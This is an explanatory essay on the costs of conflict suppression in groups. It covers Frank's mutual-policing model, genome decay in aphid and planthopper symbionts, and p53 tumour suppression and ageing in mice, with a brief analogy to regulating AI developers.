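# What it costs to suppress variation and conflict inside a group, from cells to AI developers

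## Why groups suppress variation among their parts, and the two costs that can follow

A tumour cell is an animal cell that has escaped the controls on cell division. It leaves more descendants than its neighbours, but the body sickens or dies. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts this as conflict in the strict evolutionary sense, because the body does not pass on the mutations that drive a tumour's growth through its eggs or sperm, so the spread of those mutations harms the genes it does pass on.

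The cells here are lower-level units, which are parts of a larger whole that could compete within it. Other examples are genes in a genome, workers in an ant colony and firms in an industry. Lower-level variation means the differences among such parts on which selection or competition could act. If all the cells of a body stayed identical, selection could not favour some over others, and no tumour could arise. Conflict suppression is any mechanism that stops parts from gaining at the expense of the whole, and policing is the form that detects offenders and stops them. Animal bodies suppress conflict in several ways. For example, many cells with damaged DNA kill themselves, and immune cells destroy some of the tumour cells that remain.

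But adaptation also needs variation. Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can turn into adaptation. The kind of DNA copying errors that start tumours also supply a species with new traits when they occur in eggs and sperm. So a mechanism that keeps parts from differing, or from benefiting from their differences, may protect the whole today but leave it with less variation to adapt with when conditions change.

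### Major evolutionary transitions

Groups have faced this problem many times in the history of life. In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events together in 1995. Genes joined into genomes, one microbe came to live inside another and the pair became the complex cell of plants and animals, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies with a sterile worker caste.

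*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a major transition. The parts must have lost the ability to reproduce outside the group, and there must be so little conflict among them that a biologist can treat the group as a single organism. Honeybee colonies and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions, while slime moulds, whose cells gather into a body only when they are starving, meet neither.

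Meeting the second condition requires something to suppress competition among the parts. As long as a part can gain at its neighbours' expense, selection among the parts works against selection among the wholes, and parts reproduce faster than wholes do.

### Frank's argument for mutual policing

Kinship can limit some of the conflict within a group. A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread because the relatives carry copies of it. Biologists call this process kin selection, and its strength depends on relatedness, which runs from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. The cells of a body are near-clones, but many cohesive groups are genetically mixed. In the Reflections on Papers Past interview *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), the evolutionary theorist Steven Frank recalled that theorists of the 1980s knew kin selection could not account for these mixed groups but had no other general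 process to explain them.

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, offered one. His starting point is a group that shares a fixed resource. Each member has a level of competitiveness *z*, between 0 and 1, and the group average is *Z*. Competition wastes resources, so the group's output is 1 − *Z*, and each member takes a share in proportion to *z*/*Z*. Its fitness is therefore

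*w* = (*z*/*Z*)(1 − *Z*).

Under selection, competitiveness, *z*, settles at 1 − *r*, where *r* is relatedness within the group. Clones, with *r* = 1, do not compete at all. When relatedness is one quarter, competitiveness is three quarters, and the group loses three quarters of what it could have produced. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which every member would do better if all held back, but no member gains by holding back alone.

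Now let members also invest in policing. Write *a* for one member's investment, *A* for the group average and *c* for the cost. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the fitness of a member (leaving out any direct cost of competing) as

*w* = (1 − *ca*) × [*A* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*] × [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*].

The first factor is the vigour the member has left after contributing to policing. The second is its share of the resource, of which a fraction *A* is divided equally, while members compete for the rest. The third is the group's output, which is now reduced only by the competition that policing fails to stop.

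Suppose nobody polices yet, so the group is at *Z* = 1 − *r*. A small investment in policing costs a member *c* per unit and, by improving the group, brings that member a proportional gain of 1 − *r*. Policing therefore spreads when *r* < 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, it can get started in any group whose relatedness is below 0.9. Counterintuitively, groups whose members are least related favour policing most, because they are doing so badly that a little order helps them a lot. Policing in this model removes what members would gain by competing, but it does not make them alike or peaceable, and they can remain quite competitive.

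Later work has narrowed the claim. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, noticed that Frank's formula makes policing reduce an individual's fitness less when selfishness is common. Once they dropped that assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. When they also allowed that policing might not recover everything the group had lost to selfishness, full policing did not evolve. They also found that policing persists more easily than it gets started.

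The historical record also gives reason to doubt that policing formed most groups. According to West and colleagues, complex bodies and insect colonies with permanent castes arose only where the group was a clone or the family of a pair that mated for life, and such groups had little competition to repress. They make an exception for ants, bees and wasps, whose workers destroy one another's eggs. Bourke agrees that the first bodies had no internal conflict to settle, but adds that this was possible only because genomes and cells had already brought earlier conflicts under control. He also says that conflict came back as bodies grew, since more cell divisions mean more mutations. These findings suggest that policing is instead one of the things that keep groups together once they are large or mixed.

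### How common enforcement is

It turns up in that role nearly everywhere biologists have looked. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) reviewed cooperative systems from genomes to partnerships between species in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*. They define enforcement as anything that evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners, which is very close to conflict suppression as defined above. American fruit flies evolved a way to silence the P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome, less than 40 years after it invaded them. Fig trees can drop fruits that hold the larvae of wasps that failed to pollinate them. Breeding male fairy-wrens punish helpers that experimenters have kept from helping.

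The most telling evidence in the review comes from comparisons of related species, because a pattern that repeats across them is harder to dismiss than a collection of striking cases. Among social ants, bees and wasps, workers are less likely to have active ovaries in species where policing removes their eggs more effectively. Among figs, the species that drop unpollinated fruit more readily have more cooperative wasps.

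Ågren and colleagues also built a separate mathematical model for each of several systems. Enforcement evolved in all of them over a wide range of conditions, though less readily where enforcing greatly reduced the enforcer's own fitness. They concede that their survey covers only systems where someone had looked for enforcement. It seems safe to say that enforcement is widespread, but how much of the cooperation in any one group is due to it still has to be measured.

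### Lost adaptability and overreach

Suppression has ongoing costs, such as the energy immune cells use. Two further costs are less obvious, and they differ enough that evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

One cost is lost adaptability. Suppression may leave fewer differences among the parts, and it may also weaken selection on the differences that remain. Selection is less reliable at removing harmful mutations when a population's effective size is small. Effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would have as much genetic drift, or chance change in gene frequencies, as the real one. West and colleagues describe how drift can affect microbes that live in small asexual populations inside a host. Drift disables mildly useful genes, which eventually disappear. The host may then evolve to take over the lost tasks, after which the microbe cannot live without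 it. Hosts lose abilities too. Some worms can no longer excrete their own waste and rely on resident microbes to process it.

This kind of dependence is hard to undo but not always irreversible, since some parasites have lost their mitochondria, the energy-producing compartments of complex cells. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that lower-level units repeatedly become simpler after major transitions. This simplification may make the whole more efficient if a part drops a task that its partner does better, but it harms the whole when the whole later needs what the part has lost. Suppression does not always reduce adaptability, and there is evidence from mitochondria and honeybee colonies that it can help.

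The other cost is overreach, in which a suppressor acts against parts or activities that do no harm. Autoimmunity, in which the immune system attacks the body's own healthy tissue, is a familiar biological example. Overreach usually starts when a detector mistakes something harmless for a threat. A detector's sensitivity is the share of real threats it acts against, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. It can reach perfect sensitivity by attacking everything and perfect specificity by attacking nothing. Between those extremes, raising one tends to lower the other, a trade-off that immunologists have modelled as the choice of a threshold. Overreach is worse when threats are rare. If harmless cells outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, a detector with a specificity of 99.9 per cent will still attack about a thousand harmless cells for every dangerous one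 it meets.

Harmless parts can be damaged even when the detector has picked the right target. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, point to simulations in which the silencing of mobile DNA spreads to nearby ordinary genes and disrupts them. A suppressor can also do damage through its other effects. In antagonistic pleiotropy, a gene is beneficial for one trait or at one age but harmful for another trait or at another age. For example, a gene that protects a young animal against cancer might hinder repair in an old one.

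A group that identified every offender and suppressed nothing else would avoid overreach, but it could still lose adaptability. It might later need the variation that disappeared with the offenders, or it might come to depend on whatever suppressed them. Overreach harms particular parts immediately, while lost adaptability may go unnoticed as long as the environment stays the same.

### From cells to AI developers

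In the comparison with artificial intelligence, the firms that develop it correspond to the cells, and a regulator, or a single project that absorbs the firms, corresponds to the suppressor. Central control here means one body's authority to permit, slow, stop or merge the work of AI developers. A firm that cuts back on safety to get ahead of its rivals would resemble the tumour cell. Central control might stop such a firm, but it might also reduce the range of ideas the industry tries, or halt work that endangers nobody.

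Others have drawn parts of this comparison. Frank credits the biologist Richard Alexander with extending the idea to people in 1979, when Alexander argued that laws restrain competition within a society to keep it united. Harré comes closest to the AI case in *From Firms to Computation* (2025). A table there compares a person or firm to a gene or cell, and rules, norms and legal frameworks to the networks that regulate genes. But his main concern is people and AI systems as agents inside firms, and applying the comparison to an industry under one regulator is a further step. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, Ronn attributes cancer, corporate fraud and the race to build superhuman AI to the same kind of harmful selection, and calls for global governance. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats AI systems themselves as the competing units and includes an "AI Leviathan"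 and regulation among the possible counterforces.

The analogy with cells suggests questions to investigate about firms, but it doesn't show that firms behave like cells. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, don't find the natural-selection argument about AI compelling as it stands, because processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Harré himself notes that institutions pass knowledge to one another as well as to later generations, and that people design the rules under which firms operate. West and colleagues list humans among the species that have not made a major transition, because human groups meet neither of the two conditions the researchers set. A firm can also copy a rival's idea in a month, and its staff can leave and start another firm.

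The most useful of those questions is exactly what was suppressed. Honeybee workers stop one another from laying eggs, which is very different from preventing variation in how they forage. Similarly, a rule that bars firms from releasing dangerous systems is very different from one about what they may study. Another question is how the cost was measured. A fall in the number of variants or research groups doesn't by itself show that an adaptation was lost. Showing that requires some comparison with what would have happened under weaker suppression.

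The benefits of suppression are harder to see than its costs, so anyone who counts only what can be observed in a well-policed group will miss much of the benefit. Ågren and colleagues observe that the most effective enforcement is typically the least visible, because offenders seldom test it, and that the best evidence often comes from experiments that deliberately provoke a rebellion. Bourke adds that lineages in which conflict got out of control may have died out, leaving nothing to study.

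## Bacteria that live inside insects: genome loss and mutual dependence

Aphids feed on phloem sap, the sugary fluid that carries food around a plant. The sap contains very little of the essential amino acids, which animals need to build proteins but cannot make themselves. Almost all of the 5,000 or so aphid species get these from *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside specialised cells in the aphid's body. In return, the aphid provides energy, carbon and shelter (Hoff, 2007, *When Bacteria Lose a Single DNA Base, Aphids Suffer*). Estimates of the partnership's age range from about 150 to 280 million years.

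Aphids inherit *Buchnera* from their mothers. According to *Mom Knows Best*, an article on how animals inherit microbes, the cells that house the bacteria lie next to the ovaries. *Buchnera* passes from there into the eggs, or into the embryos when the mother reproduces without sex. Biologists call this vertical transmission. In horizontal transmission, a host picks up microbes from other hosts or from the environment.

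*Buchnera* passes only from a mother aphid to her offspring, so it leaves descendants only if its aphid does. A mutation that harms the aphid therefore tends to harm the bacterium too. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, consider this vertical transmission the condition most likely to produce a mutually beneficial partnership. But vertical transmission also isolates *Buchnera* from other bacteria. Free-living bacteria often pick up DNA from their neighbours, while *Buchnera* genomes show no sign of having gained a gene this way.

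### How isolation limits conflict

Some conflict remains. Each aphid contains many *Buchnera* cells, and a mutant that divided faster while supplying fewer nutrients could make up more of the *Buchnera* in the next generation. Bennett and Moran (2015) point out in *Heritable symbiosis* that the spread of such mutants is limited, because aphids full of them have fewer young than other aphids.

Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, a preprint, modelled this conflict mathematically. A symbiont here is a microbe that lives in a long-term association with a host. In the model each of *N* hosts carries *K* symbionts, and in each generation a host has a probability *m* of receiving one symbiont from elsewhere. In the simplest version, where the symbiont's traits affect only its own reproduction, the symbionts have an effective population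 size of *K* + 2*Nm*. Suppose a selfish variant reproduces faster than the alternative by a small fraction *β*, and mutation produces the two equally often. The share of sites in the genome that carry the selfish variant then settles at

1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*β*(*K* + 2*Nm*))).

In a population of a million hosts with 1,000 symbionts each, and with an advantage of one part in ten thousand, selfish variants occupy about 55 per cent of the sites if symbionts never move between hosts. That is barely more than the 50 per cent expected from chance. If one host in a hundred receives an outside symbiont each generation, selfish variants occupy more than 98 per cent.

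When Lynch and colleagues also let symbionts affect their hosts, the symbionts usually evolved to exploit them. Strict vertical transmission could align the interests of symbionts and hosts, but only if the host population was above a critical size.

Isolation therefore suppresses conflict by weakening selection inside the host, without detecting or stopping offenders. But isolation also weakens selection against mutations that damage the bacterium.

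### How the genome shrinks

A free-living bacterium has to make most of what it needs. Inside an aphid cell, the host supplies many of those substances, so a bacterium that loses the genes for making them does no worse, and selection stops preserving those genes. The host's diet can have the same effect on the bacterial genes that make nutrients for the host. Some aphids live in galls, swellings they cause plants to grow, and Bennett and Moran think gall formation probably enriches the sap. The *Buchnera* bacteria in some of these aphids have lost the ability to make certain nutrients, which the aphids now have to get from food.

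*Buchnera* has a small effective population size, so drift can also remove genes that are still useful. Only some of a mother's bacteria enter each egg, and their descendants survive only if that egg does. The effective population size therefore depends mostly on the number of aphids, which is far smaller than the population of a typical free-living bacterium.

Without recombination, the exchange of DNA between individuals, the population cannot easily recover from the harmful mutations that spread by drift. Each bacterium inherits all of its parent's mutations. The bacteria with the fewest harmful mutations may be few in number, and sooner or later they may leave no descendants by chance. Organisms that recombine can rebuild the lost type by joining undamaged stretches of DNA from two parents, but a clonal bacterium would need a mutation that exactly reversed an earlier one, which is very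 unlikely. The best remaining bacteria carry one more harmful mutation than those that were lost, and they can disappear in the same way. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. *Extended genomes*, a review of inherited symbionts, describes how several million years of this process may leave a symbiont unable to move to a new host species, and perhaps eventually unable to live.

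The damage shows in *Buchnera*'s proteins, which are less stable than those of its free-living relatives. Bennett and Moran report that *Buchnera* constantly makes a protein that helps other proteins hold their shape. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes as much of it only under extreme heat.

Damaged genes also tend to disappear, because mutations delete bacterial DNA more often than they add to it. *Genome expansion of an obligate parthenogenesis-associated Wolbachia* (Kampfraath, Klasson and colleagues, 2019) includes this bias among the standard explanations for small symbiont genomes.

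Strains of another aphid bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, are at different stages of genome loss. In *Snapshots of a shrinking partner*, Manzano-Marín and Latorre (2016) compared five strains, each from a different aphid species. Their genomes range from 3.58 million down to 0.65 million base pairs (the units of DNA length).

| Host aphid | Does the host need this strain? | Broken genes | Share of the genome that codes for something |
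|---|---|---|---|
| *Aphis fabae* | No | 126 | 78.2% |
| *Acyrthosiphon pisum* (pea aphid) | No | 550 | 56.8% |
| *Cinara tujafilina* | Yes | 916 | 53.4% |
| *Cinara cedri* | Yes | 110 | 39.0% |
| *Tuberolachnus salignus* | Yes | Almost none | 77.5% |

The strain in the first row has the largest genome and can still grow in a laboratory dish. Broken genes accumulate in the next two strains. In *Cinara cedri* most of these genes have decayed beyond recognition, and useless DNA makes up almost half of the genome. The last strain has lost nearly all of this useless DNA, leaving a small, compact genome. These are separate lineages, so the order is an inference, but it fits what biologists have found in other symbionts.

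The host's evolution then pushes the process further, because selection favours aphids that make up for their bacteria's faults. In mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeders, the bacteria have lost most of the genes for building their outer envelope. The insects' genomes now contain genes for those tasks, and these are highly active in the cells where the bacteria live. Once the host does a job, the bacterium can lose its remaining genes for it. Bennett and Moran use this to explain why symbionts that hosts depend on have lost far more genes than disease-causing bacteria that also live only in hosts, since hosts do not evolve to keep pathogens alive.

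McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues (2024), in *How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?*, put a tipping point in genome size at about 200,000 base pairs. Bacteria with smaller genomes have no genes for making their own membranes and lack many of the genes for making proteins. Yet electron microscope images show that they have membranes. The host probably provides them, but nobody knows how.

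### A dependence that is hard to reverse

Bennett and Moran call this process an evolutionary "rabbit hole", which lineages enter easily and seldom leave. One reason is that hosts begin to depend on the bacterium for more than the service it first provided. An aphid that loses its *Buchnera* to heat, antibiotics or old age has few or no young, even on a diet with enough nutrients. Over 150 million years, aphids have accumulated mutations that are harmless or useful when *Buchnera* is present but may be damaging without it. They have also lost many of the immune genes that other insects use against the large class of bacteria that includes *Buchnera*. That loss may have made the partnership easier, but it seems to leave aphids more vulnerable to infection.

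Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, gathered experiments that removed a beneficial bacterium from its host and measured how much the host's fitness fell. The experiments covered 106 partnerships and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi and worms. Removing a vertically transmitted bacterium reduced fitness by 52 per cent on average, compared with 21 per cent for a horizontally transmitted one. The fall was largest, at 61 per cent, for vertically transmitted bacteria that supplied food.

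The pattern has exceptions. A giant marine tubeworm picks up its bacteria from the sea in every generation and cannot live without them, while aphids inherit a defensive bacterium called *Regiella* that they can lose without appreciable harm. The statistical support is also uneven. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of transmission included zero when Fisher and colleagues analysed the full data set, but not when they used only experiments that counted offspring and corrected for how closely the hosts were related.

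Their evidence on genome size is weaker. Among vertically transmitted bacteria, those with smaller genomes tended to have more dependent hosts, but the intervals again include zero, and the trend did not differ significantly from the one among horizontally transmitted bacteria. They also had age estimates for 54 of the partnerships, and hosts in older partnerships were not significantly more dependent. Dependence evidently does not just build up with time. Gerardo and Hurst mention laboratory amoebae that came to depend on their bacteria quickly enough for researchers to observe the change.

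### Two shrinking bacteria in planthoppers

The bacteria inside planthoppers, another large group of sap-feeding insects, show how far genome loss can go. The planthoppers' common ancestor carried two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, and many planthoppers have inherited both for about 263 million years. For *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) sequenced DNA from 149 planthopper species in 19 families and assembled 63 complete *Sulcia* genomes and 67 of *Vidania*. They found that both bacteria had lost many genes, and they found no clear case of either gaining one.

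The two smallest *Vidania* genomes, at 50,141 and 52,460 base pairs, are the smallest known in any bacterium, not counting structures descended from bacteria, such as mitochondria. The smallest genome biologists have designed for a bacterium that can grow on its own is about ten times as long. The ancestral *Vidania* genome was roughly three times the size of these two and had genes for making seven amino acids. The two smallest genomes have genes for making only one, phenylalanine, which insects use to harden their outer skin. They come from planthopper lineages that separated about 263 million years ago, so they must have shrunk independently, yet they have kept almost the same genes.

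Most of the gene loss happened at an uneven rate. Some of the genomes have lost less than 5 per cent of the ancestral genes, while the *Vidania* in one lineage lost 49 genes on a single branch of the tree. The researchers suggest that selection among hosts normally stops the decay, because a planthopper whose bacteria can no longer feed it leaves no young. The decay can continue if another microbe starts to supply the same nutrient or the insect changes its diet. The evidence fits this fairly well. In the two species with the smallest *Vidania* genomes, other bacteria have largely complete sets of genes for making amino acids, and one of those species belongs to a family whose young eat fungi instead of sap. But in a cave-dwelling species, the old bacteria have lost nine amino acid pathways, and the researchers could not find the missing genes anywhere in the DNA from the insect's abdomen,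 though they caution that their methods could have missed some microbes.

Some of the most extreme gene loss probably happened because the insect no longer needed the genes, which makes it a poor example of lost adaptability. The loss harms the insect only if the insect later needs the missing nutrient and has no other source.

### One missing DNA base and an aphid's tolerance of heat

Researchers can test this more directly by changing the temperature and counting the offspring. *No Evidence of Bacterial Symbionts Influencing Host Specificity in Aphis gossypii* reports that *Buchnera* in the cotton aphid is most abundant at 25 °C and falls to about a tenth of that level above 30 °C. Gerardo and Hurst call the bacterium the "weak link" under heat because high temperatures destabilise its already fragile proteins.

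Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues (2007), in *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*, traced a large difference in aphids' heat tolerance to one missing base in the DNA of their *Buchnera* bacteria. The base lies in a stretch of DNA that switches on the gene *ibpA* in hot conditions. The gene's protein probably stops other proteins from clumping when heat unfolds them. The stretch that switches the gene on normally contains eleven adenine bases in a row. In the *Buchnera* of some laboratory aphids, the run had shortened to ten, and heat hardly activated the gene.

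The mutation had appeared twice among the descendants of a single female from Wisconsin, so Dunbar and colleagues could compare aphids of almost identical ancestry. A scan of the whole *Buchnera* genome showed no other difference between the main lines they used. They warmed two-day-old aphids to about 35 °C for four hours, roughly what an aphid might experience if it fell onto hot ground, and then returned them to 20 °C.

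Most of the heated aphids with mutant *Buchnera* never reproduced. As adults they had less than 0.1 per cent as many bacteria as unheated aphids of the same kind and weighed less than 40 per cent as much. Heated aphids with normal *Buchnera* had about 30 per cent as many bacteria as their unheated counterparts and weighed about 80 per cent as much, and almost all of them reproduced.

The mutation was an advantage at cooler temperatures. At a constant 15 °C, most aphids with mutant *Buchnera* had their first young within 48 hours of becoming adults, while most of the others took longer. The aphids with mutant *Buchnera* also produced more young per day at 15 °C and 20 °C, although a smaller experiment had found no clear difference at 20 °C.

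The mutant version turned up in 13 per cent of field samples. It reached 21 per cent in one population and was absent from the Arizona and Utah samples. Dunbar and colleagues argue that a purely harmful mutation could not be so common. If it reduced an aphid's fitness by a tenth, it would have to arise more than once in every hundred aphid generations to stay at a frequency of 10 per cent, which is implausibly often. Selection probably favours it in some places or seasons.

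This is strong evidence that a tiny change in a symbiont can determine where its host can live, but less clear evidence of decay. Long runs of one base lengthen and shorten easily, and *Buchnera* in several other aphid species has a similar run in the same place. Dunbar and colleagues speculate that the run has lasted because it lets aphid lineages adjust to changing temperatures and later reverse the adjustment. If they are right, a genome that cannot regain its lost genes still has some evolvability at this site.

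### Ways out

Hosts sometimes escape a failing partner, most often by taking on another one. In the ancestor of one aphid subfamily, *Buchnera* lost its genes for making riboflavin, a vitamin, and Manzano-Marín and Latorre think this loss made *Serratia symbiotica* essential to those aphids. In the aphid *Cinara cedri*, *Buchnera* has also lost several genes for making amino acids, but *Serratia* has kept them. The aphid now needs both bacteria, and the genome of the newer one is shrinking too.

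Sometimes the newcomer replaces the old bacterium. In sharpshooters, which are large leafhoppers, a bacterium with many more nutrient-making pathways replaced one of two ancient partners. This may have helped the insects switch to xylem sap, the watery fluid that rises from a plant's roots and contains even less food than phloem sap. Several groups of weevils have also replaced a bacterium that their ancestors acquired 125 million years ago. In some planthoppers, the replacements are fungi from a group that infects insects. The study by Michalik and colleagues found these fungi in every species that lacked both ancient bacteria. *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects* describes such replacements as an important driver of insect evolution, since a new microbe may bring abilities that the old one lacked.

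But replacements are rare compared with how often new insect species arise, and the new bacterium's genome usually starts to decay too. A few insects may have come to live without any symbiont. Some leafhoppers seem to have lost theirs after switching from phloem sap to the contents of leaf cells, which are presumably more nutritious.

The genome appears to have grown in at least one inherited bacterium. Kampfraath and colleagues studied a strain of *Wolbachia*, a very common bacterium of insects and their relatives, in the springtail *Folsomia candida*. Springtails are close relatives of insects, and the eggs of this one die if heat or antibiotics remove the bacterium. The strain's genome was 1.80 million base pairs long, the largest that anyone had sequenced from *Wolbachia*, although the usual account would predict a small genome in a bacterium that its host needs. Only 2.8 per cent of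 its genes were broken, compared with 4.7 to 22.1 per cent in other strains, and it had more genes related to DNA repair than any of them.

About a quarter of this genome came from viruses that infect bacteria, so the strain did take in outside DNA. Kampfraath and colleagues inferred that the genome had grown because related strains have smaller ones. Much of the added DNA consists of virus genes and mobile elements, so a larger genome need not mean that the bacterium can do more for its host. Still, this strain shows that a bacterium can become essential to its host without its genome shrinking.

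### Was suppression the cause?

Bennett and Moran report more than 20,000 species of leafhopper, 13,000 planthoppers and 8,000 scale insects, besides aphids, and most of them rely on inherited symbionts. Without these microbes, their ancestors could not have lived on plant sap alone. *Ecological Mercenaries* finds the same pattern in insects that feed on blood. It is therefore unrealistic to compare today's aphids with one that fed on sap but kept all its independence. The benefit varies a great deal, though. Moss bugs have an equally essential symbiont and are about as old a group, but there are only about 24 species, confined to certain mosses. Nobody has measured whether insects with such symbionts form new species faster than similar insects without them. Bennett and Moran note that most of these partnerships have lasted for millions of years, so new species must usually have formed faster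 than old ones died out.

The known causes of the gene loss are drift in small clonal populations and weaker selection on genes that the insect no longer needs. Policing is not a good explanation, and Bennett and Moran wrote in 2015 that no one had yet demonstrated it in insect symbioses. Aphids and grain weevils seem to contain their bacteria with molecules like those that insects use against infections, and aphids regulate *Buchnera*'s production of amino acids. Aphids also lose some of the cells that house *Buchnera* as they age. This would be policing if they selectively destroyed the cells whose bacteria underperformed, but that is only a conjecture.

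Isolation from other bacteria seems a more likely cause of genome decay, and the earthworm symbiont *Verminephrobacter* helps to separate its effect from that of inheritance. Earthworms have passed this bacterium to their young since ancient times, but the young get it from both parents, so different strains can meet and exchange DNA. The bacterium still takes in foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk. This suggests that a long history of inheritance is not enough to cause the decay, and that isolation matters a good deal.

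These insects are therefore relevant to suppression mainly where a whole controls its parts by cutting them off from outside exchange. This isolation can gradually damage the parts, and the whole then shares their weaknesses, as the aphid does in the heat. Suppression that targeted harmful bacteria could have the opposite effect. In animals, screening in the female germ line removes some harmful mutations from mitochondria, and Bennett and Moran think this helps explain why mitochondria have avoided much of the decay seen in *Buchnera*.

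## Tumour suppression and the loss of tissue repair

Isolation limits conflict among an aphid's *Buchnera* without singling out offenders, but animal bodies have to single out offending cells because they cannot stop cell division altogether. The skin, the gut lining and the blood consist largely of short-lived cells, which stem cells replace by dividing throughout the animal's life. Each division can introduce errors into the DNA, and normal metabolism damages DNA too. Now and then a mutation makes a cell divide when it should not. The cell's descendants inherit the mutation, and any that acquire more mutations of this kind may multiply faster still. Selfish cell lineages can therefore arise in a tissue that can renew itself.

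Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, point out that cancer occurs less than once per lifetime on average, although a human body has trillions of cells that could start it. They doubt that natural selection among cells explains every stage of the disease, partly because researchers have struggled to show selection at work in precancerous cells. Whatever the explanation, tumours and healing wounds both need cells that can divide.

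### How p53, p16INK4a and ARF stop cells dividing

Cells constantly make the protein p53 and destroy it with the help of another protein, Mdm2. When DNA breaks, enzymes that detect the damage modify p53 so that it lasts longer and accumulates. It then switches on p21, a gene that halts cell division, and other genes that make the cell kill itself. The outcome depends on how severe the stress is and on the type of cell, according to *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* (Carrasco-Garcia, Moreno and colleagues, 2017). The cell may pause while it repairs its DNA, die, or enter senescence, a state in which it stays alive but never divides again.

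The protein p16INK4a stops cell division by a different route, which depends on a protein called Rb. In a resting cell, Rb binds a group of proteins called E2F, which switch on the genes for copying DNA. Growth signals activate enzymes that attach phosphate to Rb, which makes it release E2F, and the cell starts to divide. p16INK4a blocks those enzymes, but it acts more slowly than p53. Ruzankina and Brown (2007), in *Relationships between stem cell exhaustion, tumour suppression and ageing*, describe p53 and p21 as the immediate response to damage. As their levels fall, p16INK4a rises and makes the arrest permanent.

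ARF links the two systems. It comes from the same stretch of DNA as p16INK4a, but the cell reads it in a different frame and gets an unrelated protein. A cell under abnormally strong pressure to divide typically has an unusually large amount of free E2F, which switches ARF on. ARF then disables Mdm2, so p53 accumulates.

Animals without these proteins get cancer early. Most mice that lack p53 grow up apparently normal but develop tumours at about six months, according to the review *p53 as an intervention target for cancer and aging*. Ruzankina and Brown report that about 30 per cent of the most common human cancers have lost p16INK4a.

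The three proteins react to damage and to strong growth signals, not to tumours themselves. They stop cell division, which tissues also need for repair.

### Williams's argument about early benefits and late harm

In 1957 the American biologist George Williams explained how selection could favour genes that make animals age. Predators, accidents and infections would kill many animals before old age even if their bodies never declined. A gene's early effects therefore reach nearly all of its carriers, while its later effects reach only the few that survive. So selection can favour a gene that helps animals when they are young even if it harms them when they are old, a trade-off called antagonistic pleiotropy.

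Suppose a gene prevents fatal tumours in 2 per cent of young animals but halves the number of offspring that old animals produce. If old animals produce only 1 per cent of all offspring, the gene's carriers lose half a per cent of their offspring to the late harm and gain about 2 per cent from the early protection. The gene therefore spreads, although it harms every carrier that reaches old age.

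Tumour suppressors look like good candidates for genes that help early in life and do harm later. A mouse that develops cancer at six months loses much of its breeding life. If the tumour suppressor p53 also gradually used up stem cells, the shortage might not become serious until an age that few wild mice reach.

### Mice with overactive p53

The best-known evidence for this trade-off comes from mice created by accident, described in *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes* (Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2002). The researchers were trying to put a small mutation into the p53 gene of mouse stem cells, but in one batch of cells the procedure deleted more than half of the gene. Mice with one normal copy and one shortened copy had more p53 activity than ordinary mice, apparently because the shortened gene makes a protein fragment that boosts normal p53.

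The researchers followed 35 of these mice and 56 normal littermates throughout their lives. They also followed 217 mice that had one normal copy of the gene and no other.

| | Overactive p53 | Normal p53 | One copy of p53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mice | 35 | 56 | 217 |
| Share with tumours | 6% | Over 45% | Over 80% |
| Median lifespan | 96 weeks | 118 weeks | – |
| Longest lifespan | 136 weeks | 164 weeks | – |

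Only two of the mice with overactive p53 had a tumour, and neither tumour was life-threatening. Yet the group's median lifespan was about 19 per cent shorter than that of ordinary mice. They looked normal until they were a year old. By 18 months almost all had lost weight and developed hunched spines, and at two years their bones were thin and their livers, kidneys and spleens had shrunk.

Old mice with overactive p53 also repaired tissue less well than old normal mice. Tyner and colleagues made small punch wounds in the skin of young and old mice. The wounds of young mice closed equally fast whichever version of p53 they had, but old mutants healed more slowly than old normal mice. When the researchers shaved the backs of old mice, the normal mice regrew their fur well, while the mutants regrew hardly any. A drug that kills dividing blood cells reduced white cell counts equally in both groups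 of old mice, but the mutants' counts recovered less well.

The researchers suggested that the mutants' stem cells too readily stopped dividing as damage accumulated, until the organs could no longer replace the cells they lost. Later work supports this. Ruzankina and Brown report that the mutants had fewer blood-forming stem cells than normal mice and that these cells were less able to multiply. Hinkal, Gatza and colleagues found a higher share of senescent cells in the mutants' aged tissues.

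The shortened p53 may not be what caused the early ageing, because the deletion also removed one copy of 23 neighbouring genes. But Ruzankina and Brown think it is the more likely cause, partly because another group saw similar premature ageing in mice that made a different shortened form of the protein. Those mice had a median lifespan of only 32 weeks. The mutants in the 2002 study also had less time to develop tumours, so the 6 per cent figure may exaggerate their protection. However, over half of the tumours in normal mice appeared while many of the mutants were still alive. Some organs, including the heart and brain, showed no clear sign of early ageing, and the researchers often couldn't tell what had killed the animal.

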